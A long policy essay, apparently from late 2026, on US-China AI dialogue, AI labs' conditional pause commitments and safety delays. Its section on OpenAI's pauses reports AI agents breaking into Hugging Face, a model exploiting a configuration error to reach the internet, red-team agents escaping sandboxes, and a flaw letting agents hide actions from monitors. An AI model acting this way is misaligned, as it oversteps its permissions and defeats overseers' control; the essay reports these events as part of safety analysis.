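The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance, in a passage quoted by Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objected that the essay called China a "grave danger" while asking it to negotiate, and he thought this language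 had made talks harder. He recommended starting with what both countries stood to lose. Chan likewise sees room for cooperation on cyberattacks and runaway AI systems, which worry people in both countries.

Two weeks after the essay, Trump and Xi Jinping met for a summit in the United States. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

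The announced measures are close to the bottom of Amodei's ladder. An incident channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could give both governments more evidence about the danger, which affects how willing they are to accept limits. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with GPT-6 Astra, would go somewhat further. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng would lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, and working groups would continue between meetings. The talks would focus on risks that neither country can handle alone, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and accidental nuclear escalation, and wouldn't require either country to compromise its security or economic interests. Bishop was sceptical that politics would allow even this.

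The United States tightened its chip restrictions as the new dialogue began. The November rule on computing power rented abroad gave it another restriction it could offer to relax for China in return for limits on AI development. At the end of that month, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again called for keeping the export controls.

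## Company promises that depend on having a lead

In late 2026 no international agreement specified when developers should slow down, so the main rules were those the companies had written for themselves. Many of these rules depend on what rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay its most powerful systems while it has a significant lead, but it has not defined "significant lead". When the top companies are only weeks apart, each can truthfully say that it has no such lead, so none has to slow down.

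The promises take four forms. A developer may promise to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate, regardless of what its rivals do. It may promise to stop in that situation only while it is clearly ahead. It may reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a rival has already released something similar without such safeguards. Or it may promise to help a rival that is closer to building AGI.

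### From a pledge to pause to a significant lead

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, whether or not anyone else paused. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company has measures to keep the risks acceptably low.

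From October 2024, a footnote to that promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

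Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. In an appendix, Anthropic makes narrower promises that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic's promise about leads applies when it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

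The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant or how to measure one. It also requires stronger evidence to start a delay than to end it. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, so Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure. Once a delay has started, Anthropic can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies, and will have to use its judgement.

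The promise is worded the same way in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, but the definition of a highly capable model has changed. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the overall pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. If AI made research much faster but other factors slowed progress by as much, the model would not count. The promise does not apply to less capable models, even if Anthropic is a year ahead.

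Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally learn of it afterwards. They have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' systems already pose. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic does not have to publish the new version before the day it takes effect.

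Two other promises in the appendix cover rivals that take safety seriously. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it has matched their safeguards. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it might not delay. Neither promise requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

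The policy may soon change again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose policies on the speed of AI research, in addition to those on releasing dangerous models.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

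Anthropic also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written analysis of misalignment risks, not a pause.

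The new policy only partly removes this incentive. If a company would have to delay when it has a highly capable model and a significant lead, it has a reason to conclude that it has neither.

Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing even if others did not, and says the company is responsible for that impression.

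Critics thought the impression was reasonable. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier essay on such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed" to have their safeguards ready in time. The commenter found it odd to read this as meaning that they would delay only if everyone else did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have joined Anthropic because of the pledge.

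The old exit clause does not fully answer this criticism. It applied if a rival was reaching dangerous capabilities without proper safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The company changed its promise before it had become hard to keep. It had the right to do so, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep.

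Amodei still makes one promise that doesn't mention rivals. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though only the company's leaders can say whether they believe that.

### OpenAI's offer to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise to help a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

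OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values and is careful enough, and how likely it is to succeed. A close race also makes the condition harder to apply. Suppose two companies each expect to build AGI within two years, and one is 1.7 months ahead. If their arrival dates are independent, each with a standard deviation of six months, the trailing company still has a 42% chance of finishing first. Both would meet the two-year test, and OpenAI could reasonably deny that either was about to beat the other.

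OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn this offer, but it did not repeat it in its newer principles. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman published *Our principles* (2026) on 26 April. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) notes that the principles don't mention stepping aside for another project, though OpenAI does promise to be open about future changes to them.

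### Permission to relax

OpenAI's more detailed safety commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. The promise does not depend on having a lead. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

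The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safety standard all the way to a careless rival's, but still let it go most of the way. If every company had the same clause, they could all end up slightly above the standard of the least careful developer. Open-weight models could cause this fairly quickly, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. These models trail the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, so OpenAI might have to keep its full standard for only about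 half a year after reaching a dangerous capability.

OpenAI may tighten or loosen this clause soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing version for Astra.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A company could use this wording to justify relaxing its safeguards before any rival had released a dangerous model.

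Meta put a similar permission into its definition of danger. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it. Elon Musk's xAI, in its August 2025 framework, allowed itself to release a risky model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, for instance because the model would help defenders more than attackers. xAI did not mention a lead in this test, but a company could easily count the rival systems available when it weighed the benefits.

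| Form of promise | Where it appears | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whatever rivals do | Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Safeguards fall short of the danger |
| Stop whatever rivals do | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards |
| Stop only with a clear lead | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | A highly capable model, no competitor close behind, and no strong safety argument |
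| Relax if a rival has | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Relax if rivals do not adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Other developers lack similar protections |
| Help a rival that is ahead | OpenAI's Charter | A careful, value-aligned project is close to AGI |

In every case, the company itself decides whether the condition holds.

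### Why a lead condition may never apply

A promise that depends on having a lead can bind at most one company at a time, and it binds none if the leader is too close to its competitors. OpenAI's lead of 1.7 months in September 2026 disappeared within weeks, and a company with a lead that small could fairly say that a competitor would "soon" have a similar model.

Even a company that clearly qualified might not have to stop for long. If a lead counts as significant only when it is longer than *S* months, a company with a lead of *L* months can resume once its lead shrinks to *S*, so a complete stop lasts *L* − *S* months. The earlier time budget subtracts its reserve in the same way.

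| Lead at the start | Full stop if "significant" means over 1 month | Over 3 months | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 0.7 months | None | None |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| 9 months | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Two people could read Anthropic's promise in good faith and disagree about whether a six-month lead requires a five-month stop or none at all.

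The demand for clear evidence makes a stop less likely still. Suppose three months counts as significant, and the company measures its lead with the 3.6-month margin of error that applies to Epoch's scores. If the whole 90% range had to lie above three months, a company with a true lead of five months would have only a 23% chance of having to stop. If the best estimate were enough, the chance would be 82%. But that rule would also catch a company with a true lead of just 1.7 months 28% of the time. (These figures assume normally distributed errors.)

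The condition might be easier to meet later, because the first company to automate AI research could pull away from the others. If a rival were 1.7 months behind when the leader built its first highly capable model, Anthropic's promise would probably not apply, since the rival would soon have one too. If automated research then doubled the leader's speed, as in the earlier example, its lead would grow to 7.7 months after half a year. The promise might apply by then, but the leader would already have spent those six months using its AI to build more powerful AI.

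A lead condition also wastes the time that the companies' shared lead gives them. In late 2026, the American companies were at least four months ahead of China, but none was three months ahead of all the others. If each waited for a three-month lead over everyone, none would stop. They could fix this by each measuring its lead against the nearest developer that had not made the same promise. All of them could then stop together for a month or more.

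### The case for keeping a condition

An unconditional promise to stop has a serious drawback in a close race. A company that led by 1.7 months and stopped for six would end up more than four months behind, and might have little influence over how its rivals used the systems they built in the meantime. If the new leader were less careful, the stop could make a disaster more likely.

The strength of this argument depends on who would take the lead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published safety policies, so if one of them stopped, the least careful developer would probably not take the lead immediately. The argument is stronger if all three stop and a developer with no safety policy overtakes them. A promise that let a company resume only when a less careful rival was about to overtake it would address this danger more precisely than one that lapses whenever any rival is close.

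A conditional promise is also preferable because it is more honest. If a company pledges to stop but would abandon that pledge as soon as a rival caught up, governments are better off knowing this beforehand, because they might otherwise put off passing laws. Anthropic's current promise is conditional but too vague for outsiders to tell when the condition holds, so they can't tell whether the company has kept its word.

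### What would make the promise checkable

A company could promise to stop building more capable models whenever it was at least three months ahead of every developer that had not made the same promise. It would resume only after showing that its systems were safe or when its lead fell below one month. Three months may be the wrong threshold, but stating a number would let people debate it before the company had to pause.

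The number needs to be tied to a named measure, fixed in advance, because a change to an index can erase a lead, as Artificial Analysis's revisions did in September 2026. The measure would also have to cover unreleased models. In RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the closest equivalent to an IQ score for models. Evaluators could calculate it for models still in development if every company let them use the same secret text. Perplexity alone would be a poor guide to dangerous skills, and OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests.

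Anthropic has shown that it can write goals this specific. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said how it would make the comparison, and reported success in October. Readers knew what it had promised, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

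An outside judge would have to decide whether the company had a lead, because the company loses money if it is found to have one. Anthropic must ask an outside reviewer to comment on a risk report if the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. The reviewer can publish its disagreement but cannot overrule the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, including METR, that will work inside OpenAI under rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. An assessor that worked inside several companies could compare their unreleased models and report only the gap, without revealing any company's secrets.

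Companies also have to face consequences for breaking the promise. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework. That is a small penalty for a company that would gain months of progress by carrying on. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents, so breaking its promise about leads would not necessarily break the law. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of models that fail safety requirements.

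With such a regulator, governments might not need to know who was ahead. OpenAI's November proposal would require every developer to prove that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each new capability threshold. A company 1.7 months ahead would face the same test as the one behind it, and would lose its lead only if it took longer to pass.

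## What leading developers have given up so far

By early December 2026, leading developers had delayed several of their best models for safety reasons, but none had clearly given up more than a few weeks of research progress. Most of the delays kept a finished model from customers or postponed a training run, while researchers kept improving the next system. A company loses sales during such delays, and sometimes first place in the rankings, but it keeps most of its capability lead.

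### Three kinds of pause

"Pause" can mean delaying a release, delaying a training run, or slowing research, and only the last spends much of the developer's lead. A developer that delays a release can still use the finished model in-house. If it delays a training run, it waits longer for its next model, but its researchers keep improving the methods for building it. If it slows its research, it gives up those improvements too.

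Reports of Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 differ on what the company delayed for six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to the public release of its latest model. But in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei applied the six weeks to the next model, whose pretraining had not begun. Anthropic had separately stopped the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers it uses to detect misuse, and it gave no date for resuming release.

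| Period | What the developer held back | Length | Kind of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI: release of GPT-4 | About 7 months | Release |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic: general access to Mythos-class models | About 4 months | Release |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: training to prepare models for release | 2 weeks | Training |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training and research |
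| From 28 September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Next version came out 7 weeks later | Release |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic: general release of some new models | Until misuse detection improves | Release |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic: full internal use of one new model | Undisclosed | Research |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Training |
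| From November 2026 | Anthropic: capability research using each new frontier model | 14 days per model | Research |

### Keeping a finished model from customers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it trained the model further to refuse harmful requests, and more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous uses. OpenAI reported that the final version was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content.

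Some of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, because Microsoft put an early version into Bing search in February 2023, where it insulted and threatened some users. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT, based on a weaker model, in November 2022. It could wait to release GPT-4 because it was far ahead, and no rival clearly matched the model for most of a year after its release.

Anthropic had a much smaller lead when it held back its Mythos-class models over concerns about their hacking abilities. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had withheld them from general release from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". From April, selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Meanwhile,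 Anthropic built stronger safeguards for the public version, Claude Fable 5, and kept selling its other models.

Epoch AI's scores make Amodei's claim plausible. Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June, and the highest public score at the end of February was 156.2. If the February model was as good as Fable 5, Anthropic could have launched it with a lead of 6.3 points, or 5.4 months at the recent rate of progress. By June, Fable 5 was only about three weeks ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The real loss was probably smaller, since Anthropic had four months to improve the model before launch, and OpenAI may also have had better unreleased models in February.

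Anthropic mainly lost a lead in the market, because the delay gave OpenAI time to release competing products. The delay may have protected some of Anthropic's capability lead, since its researchers could still use the models and followers couldn't distil them.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited up to about seven weeks longer than the first announcement implied.

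### Stopping a training run

OpenAI paused training after incidents involving its own AI agents. In July 2026, agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls and, for two weeks, paused the training it used to prepare its latest models for release. It announced this pause on 18 August. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on Epoch's index despite the pauses.

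The next pause was shorter but broader. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI used the 11 days to attack its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers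 had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and restricted network access. It said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because a capable agent might find a difficult way. METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this by late October.

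This pause came closer to halting research than the others did, because OpenAI's staff could not use their best models for their own work. If all progress had stopped for 11 days, OpenAI would have given up about a fifth of the 1.7-month lead it had in September. The actual loss was probably smaller, since staff could still analyse results and plan experiments.

Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, left more of its research running. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it decided it needed better security and alignment first. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

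Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what Anthropic is doing during the delay. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and, before adopting major new training methods, checking whether they would make models harder to monitor. Six weeks is only enough time to start this work.

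Smaller research projects continue during the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that these projects will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

### How six weeks can cost three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland adds that the project's model probably slightly underestimates the effect.

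That model simulates AI companies whose progress depends on their computing power, their researchers and the AI systems that help them. The project's estimates are medians of results that vary widely because nobody knows how much future systems will speed up research.

In the simulation, a pretraining delay does little harm to progress because researchers can run small experiments in the meantime and use what they learn when the large run begins. The main loss is that they get the new model's help later.

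A simpler calculation gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction *x*, and its arrival slips by *D* days. The company loses *D* × *x* days of research at its old speed. At the new speed, it can make this up in

*D* × *x* / (1 + *x*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Cost of a single 6-week delay | Cost of a single 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 0.7 days |
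| 8% | 3.1 days | 1 day |
| 25% | 8.4 days | 2.8 days |
| 100% | 21 days | 7 days |

The project's estimate that a six-week delay to Anthropic's next flagship model would postpone dangerous AI by 2 to 3 days matches a research speed-up of about 5% to 8% from that model. If the model would instead double the speed of research, the same delay would postpone dangerous AI by three weeks. The effect could be nearly six weeks if the model would itself be the first with some dangerous ability, because delaying the model would also delay that ability. This may explain part of the disagreement with Amodei, since six weeks is a long wait for Anthropic's customers even if AI in general becomes dangerous only a few days later.

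### Slowing the research itself

Anthropic's new waiting period is shorter than its pretraining delay but may slow research more, because it applies again with each new frontier model. For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable. Business Today reports that safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Safety researchers therefore have a better AI assistant than capability researchers for up to two weeks.

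Lifland estimates that continuing to follow this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks, and the automation of almost all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The delays accumulate because each generation of models helps build the next. In the simple calculation, delaying two models that each double the speed of research would add 2 weeks, and delaying four would add 4.

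These estimates are again medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that Anthropic keeps a rule it has so far called an experiment. Anthropic would also have to decide which projects count as safety work, and work on controlling a model's behaviour can also make the model more useful. If Anthropic would have spent some of the 14 days testing each model anyway, the rule delays it less. A rival that doesn't wait could reach both milestones on its original schedule.

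Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one new frontier model while it finished testing and strengthened its monitoring. This could slow research in the same way as the 14-day rule, but the company hasn't said how long the restriction lasted or how much work it affected.

Moving staff might slow Anthropic more than either measure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had indefinitely reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that these moves made the announcement more than a delay. If they slowed capability research by 1% for a year, Anthropic would lose 3.7 days of progress, more than the AI Futures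 Project's estimate for the pretraining delay. With a 5% slowdown, it would lose 18 days.

Anthropic made these sacrifices while its research was speeding up. METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that speed, a company could stop all research for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the earlier pace.

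### Whether rivals used the time

Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its pretraining run but before Amodei's announcement. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Neon one point above Gemini 4 Carbon and found that it cost about 17% less per task and took about 40% less time to run. On a separate test of coding agents, Neon scored three points higher than Carbon and about the same as Anthropic's best models.

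Google was clearly not slowing down, but Neon doesn't show that Google gained from Anthropic's delay. The run that Anthropic postponed could not have produced a finished model by 18 November. On the main index, Google had slipped from first place in late October to third.

Any gain for Google should appear in 2027, around when Anthropic's delayed model would otherwise have come out. The frontier of Epoch's index has recently been rising about 1.6 points every six weeks, and in late October Google was one point behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A six-week delay to Anthropic's next flagship could therefore put Google ahead of Anthropic for a while, even if Anthropic's research barely slows.

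The earlier delays offer some evidence too. While Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and the GPT-5.5 models, and kept first place on Epoch's index until June. OpenAI began its own pause in September. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which had drawn level with GPT-6.1 Astra by 23 October. Google's Carbon then led Artificial Analysis's index in the weeks when OpenAI had planned to be selling Astra.

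Rivals were already working on all these models before the delays began, so they were probably not reacting to the delays. But a company that is about to release a model can benefit from a competitor's delay without speeding up.

### Voluntary, forced or convenient

OpenAI paused training twice, both times in response to failures it could hardly ignore. It chose how long to stop and what to fix, but the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would give up time before something went wrong. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on problems its own staff had found before release.

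Anthropic says no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted its pretraining delay. It did have reasons to want better security. In July, for example, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. It was also under pressure from former allies. Days before its stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

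Before going public, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its model weights, according to techtrenches.dev. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But the company kept releasing products, including updates to Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

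Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November announcement, so investors did not treat it as bad news. The announcement doesn't explain the whole rise, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy. Still, a delay that costs little current revenue and makes a company look responsible may be good for business.

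Better security is also in Anthropic's own interest. If the work used up three days of a four-month lead over China, Anthropic would break even on average by cutting the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by 2.5 percentage points. Even a purely selfish company might do the work on those terms. The public would benefit too, because thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards.

In his November essay, Amodei claimed more broadly that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't see sometimes leave it no choice. The four months without a general release of Mythos are the best evidence for Amodei's claim, because rivals visibly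 narrowed the gap in the market during that time. The pretraining delay is weaker evidence so far, because any lost sales would come in 2027.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the original November start date. The blogger at techtrenches.dev believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that only Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. The outside evaluators now working inside the company, including staff from METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, may be able to check when pretraining begins and what Anthropic has fixed by then.

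## Racing ahead in order to be safe

The developers that delayed models for safety in 2026 were still competing to build the most capable AI. Some defend this by saying that somebody will build it anyway, so somebody careful should get there first. Critics reply that any company could use this argument to excuse its ambitions, and that the race leaves everybody less time for safety work. Whether the argument holds depends largely on how much one company's racing speeds up the others, and on whether that company would stop once it was ahead.

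### The argument for racing

Suppose several developers could build AI able to overpower humanity, and no law or treaty will hold them all back. A careful developer that stays out of the race does not prevent this AI from being built, and makes it more likely that a careless developer builds it first. If the careful developer takes the lead, it can spend that lead on the tests and repairs that a careless one would skip.

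Being in front has other advantages. The leader sees the faults of the most capable models first, so it can warn the public with evidence instead of speculation. It also attracts researchers who want to work on the best systems, governments consult it, and rivals copy it.

Critics associate this argument most often with Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes a June 2026 post in which Anthropic said that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The column also quotes Amodei as wanting Anthropic to be "the pre-eminent company" so that it can pull the rest of the industry along.

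In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead over China, unlike a neck-and-neck race, would leave room to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage. A country's lead is usually longer than a company's, but a country also has more reason to keep its lead, since it fears defeat by a foreign power as well as lost sales.

Both versions assume that being first matters a great deal. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Mint that he doubts there will be an "intelligence explosion" that makes the winner impossible to catch, because bottlenecks will take years to solve. If he is right, a careful developer loses less by coming second.

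### The race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to get other companies to adopt them. In his November 2026 essay, he distinguishes this from the argument above, denying that it is a rush to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

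This strategy requires neither a long lead nor a pause. But Amodei admits that although a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is ahead, being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers that a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best safety practices fall well short of what superintelligence would require.

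Anthropic could be sincere about the race to the top and still be wrong to race for capability. Even if its safety practices have spread, that may not have been worth the time lost in the race.

### What the race has to gain

Suppose racing brings dangerous AI forward by *A* months and gives the careful developer a lead of *L* months, all of which it spends on a pause. The world loses *A* months of ordinary safety work and gains *L* months of pause. Racing pays only if a month of the pause is worth more than

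*A* / *L* ordinary months.

If *A* is 12 and *L* is 3, each month of the pause must produce more research than four ordinary months, which is possible if AI speeds up the work enough. At six times normal speed, the figure Greenblatt's rule gives for a late pause, three months would produce 18 months' worth of research, six more than were lost by racing.

The developer's effect on its rivals matters more than its own speed. If it sped up nobody else, it would reach dangerous AI three months early, pause for three months, and leave the world back on its original schedule. *A* would equal *L*, and each month of the pause would only have to be worth more than one ordinary month. In the example, *A* is 12 because the race also brings the rivals' systems forward by nine months. If *B* is the number of months the rivals gain, the threshold is 1 + *B*/*L*. With *B* at 9, each month of the pause must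 be worth more than 10 ordinary months for a company with a one-month lead, but only more than 2 for a country with a nine-month lead.

The result also changes a lot if the developer never spends its lead, or if the rival that would otherwise have come first is so careless that it ignores safety work others have done. The table shows how many ordinary months a month of the pause must be worth when *A* is 12 and *L* is 3.

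| Chance that the lead is never spent | Rival uses all available safety work | Rival wastes 6 months' worth | Rival wastes 9 months' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 |
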